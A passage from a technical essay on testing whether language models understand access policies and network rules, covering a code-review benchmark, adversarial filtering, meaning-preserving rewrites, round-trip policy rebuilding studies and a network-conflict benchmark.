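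GPT-4o and o3-mini are old by 2026 standards, and the study includes no recent model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Repeating the test would take little work, since the plans already exist and a policy engine does the grading.

### Amazon's Deception Benchmark

In September 2026, Amazon released the Deception Benchmark, a larger test of much newer models. AWS's *The state of AI for security* describes the task, which is to decide whether code is vulnerable or safe. The benchmark tests code review, so a good score wouldn't show that a model can write a secure configuration.

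AWS scores 9,695 of the benchmark's 14,822 samples and keeps the answers private. In 6,988 of the scored samples, the vulnerable and safe variants differ by a small fix, and both look suspicious. The other 2,707 show the same code in different deployments, and the deployment determines whether an attack would work.

The deployment samples are the closest to access and network rules. For example, a service might fetch any web address a user enters. An attacker could make it request pages from Acme's internal systems, but a Kubernetes NetworkPolicy that limits the service's outbound traffic can prevent this. If the policy selects pods labelled `app: fetcher` and the service's pod has that label, the attack fails. If the pod is labelled `app: fetch` instead and no other policy selects it, it can connect to anything and the attack works. A model that looks only at the service's code must give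 both deployments the same verdict, so it can never get the pair right. The prompt also has to establish that the cluster enforces its network policies.

AWS tested 12 models with two prompts. The direct prompt asked for a verdict, and the proof-of-exploit prompt asked the model to prove that an attacker could exploit the flaw. Here are the error rates for eight of the models:

| Model | Safe code flagged, direct | Vulnerable code missed, direct | Safe code flagged, proof | Vulnerable code missed, proof |
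|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.7% | 0.2% | 32.5% | 16.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 0.1% | 42.7% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.7% | 2.2% | 31.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2% | 1.1% | 10.2% | 44.2% |
| Mistral Large | 99.0% | 0.0% | 49.3% | 20.6% |

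No model kept both error rates below 10%, which AWS considers the minimum for practical use. AWS reports no results for GPT-6 Astra.

The published figures don't include a score for pairs, but they set limits on it. If a model flags a share *a* of the vulnerable members and clears a share *b* of the safe ones, the share of pairs it gets right is at least a + b − 1 and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*. With the direct prompt, Claude Opus 5 would get between 53.3% and 58.5% of pairs right, Claude Opus 4.8 just over 4%, and Mistral Large 1%. Mistral Large's accuracy on single items was 52.2%, close to chance, because it flagged nearly everything. These limits assume that every scored sample has one partner, which is only approximately true because AWS removes disputed samples individually.

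With the second prompt, which demanded proof, the share of safe code that GPT-5.4 flagged fell by 71 points and the share of vulnerable code by 32. If the model had learned nothing about the safeguards, the two shares should have fallen about equally. It must have had some information about which safeguards worked that the direct prompt didn't bring out. This complicates AWS's explanation of the false alarms, which matches the imitation view: models "see a vulnerability pattern and stop reasoning".

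AWS reports worse results on the deployment samples, where models flagged the code but didn't account for the network policy beside it. It gives no separate error rates for these samples, so it isn't clear how much worse the results were or whether Claude Opus 5 also had this problem.

The benchmark gives a model one answer and no tools. Help Net Security's *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* (2026) cautions that the results don't directly measure complete security products, which can check their findings in several steps. AWS replies that extra steps may add little, because a working exploit proves that code is vulnerable but nothing comparable proves that code is safe. This argument is reasonable for programs in general but much weaker for access policies, where AWS's own Zelkova can prove that a policy stays within a limit, and for network rules, where a tool can attempt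 the connection. The study of code repositories also found that agents, which can take several steps and use tools, were better than models alone at telling vulnerable functions from repaired ones.

### Keeping the items that models fail

AWS generated each sample, tested it on leading models, and repeatedly made it harder and retested it. It discarded samples that a model got right easily. Researchers call removing easy items from an existing set adversarial filtering, and using a model's failures to guide the writing of new items introduces the same bias.

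Filtering raises error rates by design. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10 of 100 safe configurations. If the tester removes 80 of the 90 that the model judged correctly, its error rate rises from 10% to 50% (10 of 20), although the model hasn't changed. The 41.5% for Claude Opus 5 is therefore a rate on code chosen to mislead models, and it would be a mistake to expect the same rate on a company's ordinary code.

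The filtering probably affected safe samples most. With the direct prompt, every model caught at least 94.8% of the vulnerable samples, so missed detections can't explain why those samples survived the filtering. A safe sample likely stayed in when models wrongly flagged it as vulnerable, and its vulnerable partner stayed with it. If so, the filtering inflated the false-alarm rate more than the rate of missed vulnerabilities.

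Filtering may also distort comparisons between models, though this is less certain. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four sets of language questions, using each of 18 models in turn as the adversary, the model used to determine which questions to remove. Their method trains many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representations, removes the questions that most of them answer correctly, and repeats. On one set, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with a strong adversary. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of adversary, and filtering lowered a model's score most when the adversary was built on the same base model.

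Those models were much smaller than today's, and rankings don't always change. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) kept questions that scored above a threshold for provoking biased answers. Raising the threshold changed the scores but barely changed the models' order.

The Deception Benchmark's results are hard to interpret without knowing which models AWS hardened the samples against, and the announcement identifies them only as "frontier models". With the direct prompt, Claude Opus 5 flagged less than half as much safe code as Claude Opus 4.8. That could reflect real progress, but it could also arise if AWS hardened the samples against Opus 4.8 or a close relative and finished before Opus 5 was available. The two models are much closer with the proof-of-exploit prompt, at 24.9% and 32.5%, which is a reason not to put too much weight on the larger gap.

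Filtering can also leave a test with many questions whose official answers are doubtful, because a model that correctly answers a wrongly labelled question appears to fail it. Phang and colleagues found that human annotators had disagreed on a disproportionate number of the surviving questions. To guard against this, AWS had several reviewers examine each label without seeing one another's decisions, and it moved disputed samples to the unscored set instead of relabelling them. People then checked 100 randomly chosen scored samples and found no errors, which is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%. That is far too low to explain false alarms on 41.5% of safe code.

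A tester of access policies can avoid this bias by choosing hard items for a property of the rule, such as a Deny that depends on a wildcard, before testing any model on them. If the tester filters by model failures instead, it is fairest to name the models used for filtering, leave them out of the ranking, and also publish every model's score on the unfiltered pairs.

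## Rewrites that change the text and keep the meaning

A minimal pair tests whether a model's answer changes when the meaning of a rule changes. The reverse test changes the text but keeps the meaning, so the answer should stay the same. The partial competence view predicts that it usually will, while the imitation view predicts that the answer will often change.

Software engineers call this kind of check metamorphic testing. Peng, Wang and Zhu (2026) describe it in *Cross-Cutting Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Code via Metamorphic Testing* as a change to an input and a relation that the output should then satisfy. It is useful when nobody knows the right answer in advance. Most of their input changes are attacks, such as adding an always-true condition to a database query, and the program's output should stay safe. For a rewrite that keeps the meaning, the relation is that the answer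 shouldn't change.

### Rewrites for access and network rules

Each of these rewrites normally leaves every decision unchanged, but each can go wrong:

| Rewrite | Example | When it changes the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder statements | Put a Deny before an Allow | In a first-match firewall, if the rules overlap and have different effects |
| Split a statement | Replace one Allow on two folders with an Allow for each | If the split separates conditions that must hold together |
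| Merge statements | Combine two Allows that differ only in their folder | If the statements differ in more than one field |
| Rename consistently | Change `developers` to `role-a` and `acme` to `bucket-b` everywhere | If a wildcard matches part of the old name |
| Halve an address range | Replace 203.0.113.0/24 with 203.0.113.0/25 and 203.0.113.128/25 | If the halves go into separate Deny statements |
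| Add a redundant rule | Add an Allow on `project-data/reports/*` beside the one on `project-data/*` | If the new Allow leaves out the address condition |

Reordering the statements in an AWS access policy never changes what the policy allows. Order matters in a first-match firewall, but a tester can still safely swap neighbouring rules if they have the same action or if no connection matches both.

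Merging two statements can grant new access. For example, if one statement allows reading `project-data/*` and another allows writing to `uploads/*`, a single statement that lists both actions and both folders also allows writing to `project-data/*`, because AWS accepts any combination of the listed actions and folders.

Splitting an address range in half can change the meaning of the version of Acme's policy that denies reads from outside the company network. If the tester writes one Deny for every address outside the lower half and another for every address outside the upper half, every address matches at least one Deny, so the policy blocks all reads.

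Renaming needs care because part of a name can carry meaning. If the tester renamed the payroll folder to `folder-7`, the drifted policy would no longer expose it. Renaming also changes the requests, so the tester has to check that P′(r(q)) = P(q) for every request q, where r is the renaming. A solver can do this, and it would catch all the mistakes above.

Neutral and misleading names test different things, so testers should report their results separately. Changing `developers` to `role-a` removes a hint, and a model that fails after the change was relying on the name. Labelling the drifted statement "ProjectDataOnly" adds a false hint, and a model that fails only with that label can work out the rule but follows the label instead. Neutral names can also remove a necessary fact. Once `project-payroll` has become `folder-7`, nobody can tell whether a policy exposes sensitive data unless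 the prompt identifies the sensitive folder.

### Scoring consistency

Let P₁ to Pₖ be rewrites of a policy P, and take n test requests. With M(P, q) again standing for the model's answer about request q under policy P, a simple score is

**Stability = (number of cases where M(Pᵢ, q) = M(P, q)) ÷ (k × n)**

If a rewrite renames anything, the request has to use the new names too.

This score doesn't require an oracle, so a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a perfect score. The tester therefore has to combine rewrites with an edit that does change the meaning. Here are three ways a model might answer when a developer on the company network asks to read `acme/project-payroll/salaries.csv`:

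| Model's habit | Intended policy | Intended, address range halved | Drifted, no label | Drifted, labelled "ProjectDataOnly" | Stability | All four right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the asterisk at a slash | deny | deny | deny | deny | 100% | No |
| Trusts labels | deny | deny | allow | deny | 50% | No |
| Applies the pattern correctly | deny | deny | allow | allow | 100% | Yes |

Giving credit only when all four answers are right separates the last model from the others. The tester should also report stability, which shows whether a failing model changes its answer or makes the same mistake each time.

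Many models generate text partly at random, so some answers change even when the question stays the same. The tester should therefore repeat the original question several times to measure how often this happens. If 6% of answers change on repetition and 8% change after a rewrite, the rewrite accounts for only about two percentage points.

### Rewording a request for a policy

To test generation, the tester rewords the request and has the model write a policy for each wording in a separate conversation. Two wordings might be:

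- "Let the developers role read everything in acme/project-data/ from 203.0.113.0/24."
- "Connections from 203.0.113.0/24 should be able to read any file in acme/project-data/, provided they use the developers role."

The resulting policies may differ in labels, order and layout, so the tester compares them with a solver. Suppose five wordings produce three policies with `project-data/*` and two with `project-*`, all otherwise equivalent. Of the ten possible pairs, three match within the first group and one within the second, so the consistency score is 4/10.

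No solver can confirm that two English sentences mean the same thing, so a person has to check the wordings. For example, "only developers may read project files" restricts who can read the files, while "developers may read only project files" restricts what developers can read. The tester can avoid some of this checking by rewriting an existing policy instead of the request. The tester could give the model one of several equivalent policies and ask it to add read access for auditors. The edited policies should then be equivalent too.

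### Evidence from ordinary program code

Four studies have applied related tests to ordinary programs in Python, C and C++. They don't cover access policies, firewall rules or Terraform, so their figures don't show how well models handle infrastructure rules. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, both from late 2025.

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, asked nine models to predict what Python programs would output. They then rewrote the programs in five ways and ran each rewritten version to check that it still passed the original tests. One rewrite replaced variable names with random letters. Another, partial loop unrolling, took the last one or two rounds of a loop and placed them after it. These are the shares of programs that four of the models got right, on a set of 479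 contest programs called LiveCodeBench:

| Model | Original | Variables renamed | Comparison reversed | If and else swapped | For loop changed to while | Loop partly unrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 98.5% | 81.0% | 78.3% | 72.4% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 100% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 71.4% | 55.3% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.6% | 76.6% | 58.5% | 50.7% | 49.1% | 18.4% |
| CodeGemma | 33.2% | 38.0% | 31.7% | 28.4% | 26.3% | 10.9% |

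Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that even the strongest models lack a stable grasp of what programs mean. But the largest drops in accuracy may have occurred because many programs could not be rewritten. After loop unrolling, all nine models kept between 24% and 33% of their original accuracy, whether they had started at 33% or 100%. This would happen if only about three in ten programs had a suitable loop and the rest counted as failures. The paper doesn't report how many programs each rewrite could apply to, so the columns for loops and branches are weak evidence.

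Renaming is a better test because nearly every program has something to rename. It barely changed GPT-5.2's score but lowered Gemini 3's by almost 32 points. On CruxEval, a second test set with 800 functions, GPT-5.2 gained one point and Gemini 3 lost more than ten. Several smaller models improved on LiveCodeBench, but they may have benefited from an extra attempt, since each program had up to two renamed versions.

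For 36.5% of the programs in the study, SemCoder, a small model trained to reason through code, failed on the original version but succeeded on at least one rewrite. Programs without a suitable loop can't explain this result, and it shows that the model's answers weren't stable. However, with up to ten rewrites per program, some successes would occur by chance. Running each original ten times would show how many.

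Experts also read the models' explanations for correct predictions on the original programs. They judged the reasoning flawed in 0.2% of cases for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, 10.3% for Qwen2.5-Coder and 50% for Mistral 7B. Gemini 3 still lost many correct answers after renaming, even though the experts rarely found flaws in its explanations.

A tester can also ask a model directly whether two programs are equivalent. *Assessing Code Understanding in LLMs* (Laneve, Spanò and colleagues, 2025) tested seven chatbots this way, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, using 11 small Python programs and two rewrites based on standard compiler techniques. One rewrite changed how a program copied values between variables, and the other replaced fixed values with calculations that produced them. The chatbots wrongly judged equivalent programs to be different in about 41% of cases, or 29%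 when the prompt named the techniques.

Laneve and colleagues also included programs with a small bug. Without the techniques in the prompt, the chatbots recognised 93% of the broken programs but only 54% of the equivalent ones. Much of their apparent skill was a tendency to answer "not equivalent", which a test with only broken programs would not have revealed. This is another reason to combine rewrites with real changes of meaning.

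### Stable answers that are wrong

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report the clearest case of consistent but poor answers in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* They trained two versions of each of five small open models, with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each, to detect vulnerable C and C++ functions. One version gave only a verdict, and the other explained its reasoning first. They then tested the models on code rewritten in seven ways, such as using random names or adding spaces, comments or code that never runs.

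The rewrites lowered the F1 scores of the verdict-only models by 3.86 to 7.21 points. The scores of the models that reasoned first mostly fell by no more than 1.12 points, and a few rose. Despite this stability, the reasoning models were right only 52% to 54% of the time when Huang and colleagues trained and tested them on vulnerable functions and their repaired versions. About 56% of the functions in that dataset were vulnerable, so always answering "vulnerable" would have done slightly better.

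Part of the stability may come from the low scores, since a model close to guessing has little accuracy to lose. F1 can also stay the same when individual verdicts flip in opposite directions. To measure stability properly, a tester has to compare the verdicts for each function before and after the rewrite.

The low accuracy also needs some caution, because even a model that understands the code will score badly if many labels are wrong. Huang and colleagues combined three public datasets and cite evidence only that more than half the labels in each are right.

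*SV-TrustEval-C* (Li, Branco and colleagues, 2025) takes correctness into account in its consistency score. The researchers started with 377 synthetic C files, each containing a safe and an unsafe function, and generated variants with extra branches. They replaced function names that revealed the answer with neutral ones, and words such as "good" and "bad" with words such as "cat" and "apple". They tested eleven models, including GPT-4-turbo and Llama 3.1 405B.

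In one task, the model had to choose a condition that fixed a vulnerability while keeping the program working. The consistency score for this task is

**Consistency = (cases with both the fix and the original safe function judged correctly) ÷ (all cases)**

CodeQwen1.5 chose the right fix in 33.74% of cases and Gemma 7B in 41.59% when the prompt included worked examples, yet both had a consistency of 0%. Li, Branco and colleagues conclude that their successes don't reflect real understanding. But CodeQwen1.5 had judged none of the original safe functions correctly, and Gemma had judged only 0.53% correctly. Their consistency therefore had to be at or near zero, however well they did on the fixes. The result shows that these models called almost everything vulnerable, but it says little about whether rewriting changed their answers. For that, the tester should divide by the cases that the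 model got right in their original form:

**Retention = (cases right before and after the rewrite) ÷ (cases right before it)**

Extra branches did seem to lower GPT-4-turbo's accuracy on the same task. Without worked examples, it was right on 66.31% of the simplest programs and 0.61% of a similar group with added branches. It often answered "unknown", so the drop may reflect a tendency to avoid definite answers. On another task, which asked whether altered code was vulnerable, adding similar branches lowered its accuracy only from 43.59% to 41.46%.

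The study also capped answers at 50 tokens, which left little room for reasoning. Laneve and colleagues noticed that chatbots made more mistakes when told to be brief, although they didn't measure the effect. The scores in *SV-TrustEval-C* may therefore understate what the tested models could do.

### Memorised test items

Exposure during training could also explain Gemini 3's perfect score on LiveCodeBench. The benchmark dates from 2024, so both Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 may have seen its programs. A model may likewise have read a published access policy in AWS's documentation, along with the explanation beside it. Rewriting these programs and policies can make them harder for a model to recognise.

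*CODEMORPH* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on StarCoder, a 15.5-billion-parameter code model. StarCoder's training data is public, so the researchers could choose 100 files that they knew were in it. GPT-4-class models applied a series of rewrites to each file from a list of 26, which included changing names, rearranging conditions and adding functions that never run. After each step, a compiler or syntax checker checked the code, and three other models voted on whether its meaning had stayed the same. People then checked the finished versions.

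In a trial on two files, single rewrites had little effect, and StarCoder completed 94.3% of the tasks correctly. Combined rewrites had a larger effect. StarCoder's accuracy at filling in missing lines was 24.67 points lower on the rewritten files than on the originals, and 45 points lower for single missing lines in Python. A tester who changes only the bucket names in a well-known policy may therefore leave it easy to recognise.

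Rao and colleagues attribute the fall to StarCoder's loss of memorised patterns. But the rewritten files also contained unusual structures and useless code, which could make the missing lines harder to predict in any file. The experiment had no comparison group of files that StarCoder had never seen. With one, the effect of memory would be

**(fall on files from the training data) − (fall on new files)**

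For access policies, the tester could apply the same rewrites to published examples and to newly written policies of similar length and difficulty. A larger drop in performance on the published examples would suggest memorisation.

### When unfamiliar text is simply harder

Unfamiliar text may be harder to read for reasons unrelated to security. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska cite research in which renaming also made code harder for people to understand. A model could understand exactly how a Deny works and still misread a policy with twelve redundant statements.

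The tester can check this explanation by applying the same rewrites to rules that have the same structure but no connection to security. For example, an office printer might print a file in colour if the request comes from a certain role and address range and the file's path matches a pattern, unless another rule forbids it. These rules follow the same logic as an access policy, and the tester can split, merge, reorder and rename them in the same ways.

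Suppose rewriting the text lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 70% on access decisions and from 91% to 73% on printing decisions. Only two of the 20 points lost on access decisions then seem specific to security. If accuracy on printing decisions had stayed at 91%, it would be much more likely that the model had relied on the familiar look of secure policies.

Equal falls across subjects wouldn't rule out imitation, because a model might depend on familiar wording in all of them. To narrow down the cause, the tester can also ask about each part of a decision. After splitting Acme's address range in two, for example, the tester could ask whether 203.0.113.40 falls within either block, whether the path matches, and whether the policy allows the read. If the model confirms that every condition holds but now answers that AWS would deny the request, trouble reading the new text probably didn't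 cause the error.

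## Explaining, rebuilding and applying the same policy

A model that answers questions about a policy consistently, however they are worded, can still contradict itself when the task changes. It might correctly describe Acme's drifted policy as opening every file whose path begins with "project-", then answer that a developer can't read the payroll file. The imitation view predicts contradictions like this, while the partial competence view predicts mostly consistent answers across tasks.

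### The round-trip experiment

Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Access Control Policy Synthesis and Summarization*, tested this on 580 AWS policies. The collection consists of 41 policies from AWS user forums and mutants of them. For each policy P, a model had four tasks:

1. Explain P in ordinary language, with enough detail for another person or model to write an equivalent policy.
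2. In a fresh context, write a policy P′ from that explanation alone.
3. Explain P′.
4. Separately, predict whether P allows or denies each of 20 requests, of which it should allow ten and deny ten.

Quacky then checked whether P and P′ allow the same requests. The researchers compared the two explanations by using a small language model to turn each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They scored each pair of embeddings by cosine similarity, which is highest when the two point in the same direction.

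These are the results for Grok 3, which did best on all three measures, and for the whole group of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering:

| Measure | Grok 3 | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two explanations | 96.0% | 90.7–96.0% |
| Rebuilt policies equivalent to the original | 93.7% | 36.0–93.7% |
| Requests predicted correctly | 67.9% | 59.1–67.9% |

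Models without this kind of reasoning rebuilt between 15.4% and 45.8% of the policies correctly.

The paper also gives a range of 86.4–93.7% for the reasoning models' rebuilding scores. It describes Claude as an outlier that rebuilt policies poorly despite consistent explanations. The two ranges are therefore compatible if Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the version in this experiment, scored 36.0% and every other reasoning model scored at least 86.4%.

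Vatsa and colleagues attribute Claude's result to "architectural limitations", but the model's settings may explain it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasons at length only when the user turns that mode on, and 36.0% is within the range for non-reasoning models. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, rewrote the 41 forum policies in another part of the study, and all but five of the new versions (88%) were equivalent to the originals. That set was smaller, however, and didn't include the mutants.

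### Rebuilding a policy without applying it

Grok 3's scores are hard to reconcile. If it could rebuild almost every policy exactly, it should have been able to tell what those policies allow. Yet it got nearly a third of the requests wrong, compared with the half that guessing would have got wrong.

The policies that Grok 3 failed to rebuild can't explain the whole gap. Its predictions were 67.9% accurate on average, so it predicted all 20 requests correctly for at most 67.9% of the policies. But it rebuilt 93.7% of them, so for at least a quarter of the policies it produced an exact equivalent and also got a prediction wrong. The true share is probably higher. If Grok 3 had predicted every request correctly for some policies and been right half the time on the rest, an average of 67.9% would mean that it got every request right for only about 36% of the policies.

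The informal-to-formal asymmetry doesn't explain this, because a prediction requires no formal writing. A better explanation is transcription. The prompt asked for enough detail to reconstruct the policy, and the easiest way to provide that is to repeat the policy's own wording. For Acme's drifted policy, an explanation could read:

> The developers role is allowed to perform s3:GetObject on acme/project-* if the source address is in 203.0.113.0/24.

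A model can turn this sentence back into a policy by putting each item into the right field, without knowing that the asterisk matches slashes or that the pattern includes the payroll folder. But it has to compare the pattern with the path to predict whether a developer can read `acme/project-payroll/salaries.csv`.

A model can also rebuild a policy correctly from a wrong explanation if it makes the same mistake in both steps. Suppose a model treats an asterisk as stopping at a slash. It explains `project-data/*` as "files directly inside project-data, but not in its subfolders". Given that sentence in a fresh context, it writes `project-data/*` again, because that is how it would express the restriction. The solver reports that the policies are equivalent, although the explanation is wrong and the model will mispredict every request for a file in a subfolder.

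Results from other subjects fit the transcription hypothesis. When Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example of a concept, copying the definition did not help, and the models were no better at producing examples than at judging them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the seven models at producing examples, failed 23% of the time and misjudged about the same share of existing examples. For policies, where a model can copy, rebuilding was far more accurate than prediction. But the comparison is loose, because writing a poem and rebuilding an access policy require different skills.

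Non-reasoning models could also have copied the policies into their explanations, but they may have rebuilt so few because they copied less carefully. Leaving out one condition or one Deny is enough to make the rebuilt policy more permissive, and Vatsa and colleagues report severe problems with permissiveness in this group. Rebuilding a policy well may therefore show that a model recorded all its details, which is useful but isn't the same as knowing what the policy permits. To test this, a researcher could measure how much of each policy's wording appears in its explanation and check whether the models that quote most also rebuild best.

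### Other reasons for wrong predictions

The low prediction scores may also reflect how difficult the requests were. Vatsa and colleagues describe the requests as diverse and say they generated them systematically from each policy, but this doesn't establish their difficulty. In the earlier study of GPT-4, Vatsa and colleagues randomly combined storage actions with generated paths. Such requests often have nothing to do with the policy, so a model should easily deny them. Scores below 70% would be very poor if the 20 requests were similar to these, but less alarming if many differed from an allowed request by a single character.

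A model might deny an allowed request because the path looks malformed. To summarise the musician's policy, the same researchers sampled at random from the paths it allows, and one was `mp3s/A1/mEYWD'QZ_.mp3`. A request can also leave out a relevant fact. If the policy requires a company address and the question doesn't mention any address, a model could reasonably assume that the developer is in the office.

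An average also hides whether a model is too strict or too permissive. A model that denied all ten forbidden requests and allowed only 3.6 of the ten permitted ones would score 68%. A model with the opposite bias would get the same score, but its errors would expose data rather than just obstruct people's work. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), which tests whether models obey access rules for databases, reports a leakage rate based on the queries that a model permits but the policy denies. It also groups policies by length, which would help here too, because a model might apply a one-line policy reliably but overlook a Deny in a long one.

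Errors in the answer key can't account for much. Quacky's collection includes 41 policies that allow no requests at all, so ten correctly labelled "allow" requests can't exist for any of them. Even if all of those labels were wrong, they would affect about 410 of the 11,600 predictions, or 3.5%. The solver's encoding may also count some impossible requests as allowed, so a model with good knowledge of AWS would be marked wrong for sensibly denying them, though it isn't known how often this happened.

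The small number of original policies is another reason for caution. Each has about 13 mutants on average, so a model that gets one unusual condition wrong can repeat the mistake on the original and all its mutants. The 11,600 predictions therefore provide much less evidence than 11,600 independent predictions would.

### Why similar explanations can differ in meaning

Vatsa and colleagues take the high similarity scores as a sign that models' ability to explain policies "has matured". The scores are weak support for that claim. Consider two explanations:

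- "Developers on the company network can read every file whose path begins with acme/project-data/."
- "Developers on the company network can read every file whose path begins with acme/project-."

The two explanations share nearly all their words, so their embeddings will probably be close, even though only one describes a policy that exposes the payroll folder. Embeddings are useful for finding texts on the same topic, but two explanations of closely related policies will always share a topic.

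Claude's results show how little the score reveals about access. If it rebuilt 36.0% of the policies correctly, the other 64% came back with a different meaning. Its average similarity was still at least 90.7%. Even if every correctly rebuilt policy had a perfect score, the explanations of the altered ones must have averaged at least 85%:

(0.907 − 0.36 × 1) ÷ 0.64 ≈ 0.85

A baseline would make the scores easier to interpret. The researchers could compare a model's explanation of each forum policy with its explanation of a mutant that allows different requests. If those pairs also scored 95%, a round-trip score of 96% would mean almost nothing.

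Research on translating ordinary language into formal logic offers stricter comparisons. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026), an audit of textbook mathematics rewritten for the proof checker Lean, uses a language model to judge whether the formal statement implies the textbook's and whether the textbook's implies the formal one. The statements count as equivalent only if both answers are yes. For policies, the model would judge whether the second explanation allows everything the first does, and whether the first allows everything the second does. For Acme, the answer would be yes in one direction and no in the other, which would also show that the drifted version is broader.

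*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) compares the two versions clause by clause in both directions. This would expose a missing address condition even if the omission barely changed the similarity of two long texts. Both methods still depend on a language model as judge, and if the judge and the model it is grading both wrongly treat an asterisk as stopping at a slash, the judge will miss the error.

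Agreement between explanations also doesn't show that they are accurate. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) warns that a round trip can produce two versions that agree with each other but both misrepresent the original. Comparing P′ with P avoids part of this problem, because P is the original policy and the solver can determine exactly what it allows. But the experiment compares the two explanations only with each other.

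### Evidence from newer work

Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet date from early 2025, and apparently no one has published a replication of the round trip with models as recent as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do.

The closest later work is a system for writing policies from existing software. Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reparo*, had one set of models read an application's code, comments and documentation and write an access policy. A different set read the same material and wrote test requests, each with an expected decision. The policy language's own engine then ran the policy on these requests. The researchers did this for 228 GitHub repositories in three policy languages:

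| Language | Policy decisions that matched the expected ones |
|---|---|
| OpenFGA | 98.2–99.6% |
| Cedar | 82.0–86.5% |
| Rego | 76.3–80.2% |

The researchers reviewed 390 of the test cases by hand and confirmed between 91.5% and 96.9% as correct. That is far better than the 59.1–67.9% in the round-trip experiment, but this task was easier. The models chose their own requests, so they could keep to clear cases, and they worked from a description of the application rather than interpreting a finished policy.

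Mostofa and colleagues also caution that the policy and the tests can share errors because they come from the same evidence. In one repository, an online bookshop, publishers can view their own books, and an exception recorded in a comment deep in the code allows a publisher called Dante to view one book that belongs to William. If both sets of models overlooked the comment, the policy would deny Dante's request and the test would expect a denial, so the test would pass. Using separate models for the policy and the tests makes identical errors less likely but doesn't help when both miss the same fact.

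### A stricter round trip

The round trip tests understanding better if the model can't copy from the original policy. The prompt can forbid wildcards, field names, action names and address blocks in the explanation, and a short program can reject any explanation that contains them. Folder and role names have to stay, since nobody could rebuild the policy without them. The prompt should also ask what people can access overall, because a statement-by-statement explanation preserves the policy's structure.

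The musician's policy, which allows everything and then denies all but two groups of files, shows the difference. An explanation that follows the rules would be "The public can read files ending in .mp3 under mp3s/A1 and files ending in .txt under lyrics/A1, at any depth, and nothing else." From this, a model would probably write a single statement, with resource names shortened here:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
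  "Principal": "*",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": ["mp3s/A1/*.mp3", "lyrics/A1/*.txt"]
}
```

This version is equivalent to the original but looks nothing like it, so the model can't have copied the structure. It must have worked out the combined effect of the Allow and the double negative.

Misreadings can still cancel out when quotation is banned, so someone else has to use the explanation. The tester could give it to people who know AWS policies well and have them decide a set of requests without seeing the policy. If they follow the claim that developers can't read subfolders, their answers will differ from the solver's. They can also report when an explanation is too vague to decide a request, which lets the tester distinguish poor explaining from poor rebuilding.

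Testing a model on a made-up policy language would show how much it can achieve by copying alone. The tester replaces Allow, Deny and the field names with undefined, invented words such as "blick" and "dorn". Nobody could tell whether such a policy allows a request, but a model could still report that the second statement "dorns" a certain folder and rebuild the policy from that report. The tester then restores the real words and checks equivalence as usual. If a model rebuilds 90% of these policies when it is allowed to quote them, a score of 93.7% on real policies is no evidence of understanding.

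The requests for prediction should lie near the boundary between what the policy allows and what it denies, have realistic names and include every relevant fact. For Acme's intended policy, these could include a file in a subfolder of `project-data`, the neighbouring file `project-data.zip`, and a read from 203.0.114.0, the first address above the permitted block. The combined results would help to identify the cause of a failure:

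| Rebuilt policy, quotation allowed | Rebuilt policy, quotation banned | Requests near the boundary | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Not equivalent | Mostly wrong | The model copied the policy |
| Equivalent | Not equivalent | Mostly right | The model can apply the policy but can't describe it precisely |
| Equivalent | Equivalent | Mostly wrong | A misreading cancels out, or the form of the requests confuses the model |
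| Equivalent | Equivalent | Mostly right | The model works out what the policy permits |

When a model rebuilds policies without quoting them but mispredicts requests, its errors can help show whether it misunderstood the policy or the requests. If it predicts that every file in a subfolder will be denied and gets everything else right, it is probably misreading the asterisk. If its errors don't relate to any part of the policy, the tester should reword the same requests more plainly and try again.

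## Whether network-rule errors come from missing facts or poor reasoning

A model can also give a wrong answer because it lacks a fact that decides the case. For an access policy, the tester can usually prevent this by putting the whole policy and the relevant folder names in the prompt. This is harder for network rules, because whether a new rule breaks an existing one can depend on which group a machine belongs to, which route its traffic takes and how much a link can carry. Network rules are therefore useful for testing the partial competence view, which predicts that supplying a short, relevant fact will correct many errors, while the imitation view predicts that it will help little.

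### Conflicts that depend on group membership

Zhang and colleagues built NetInspector-Bench to measure whether models notice that a new rule would violate a standing policy. It has 2,224 samples from a campus network, a company network and a wide-area network, which links distant sites. In 437 of them, the new rule violates a policy:

| Type of violation | What makes the rules conflict | Samples |
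|---|---|---|
| Negation | One rule allows the traffic that the other denies | 57 |
| Hierarchy | A specific permission defeats a block on a parent group | 63 |
| Synonym | Two names for one service, such as "ssh" and "secure shell", hide a clash | 53 |
| Path | The rules send the same traffic through incompatible devices | 87 |
| Time | Contradictory rules for one group apply at overlapping times | 50 |
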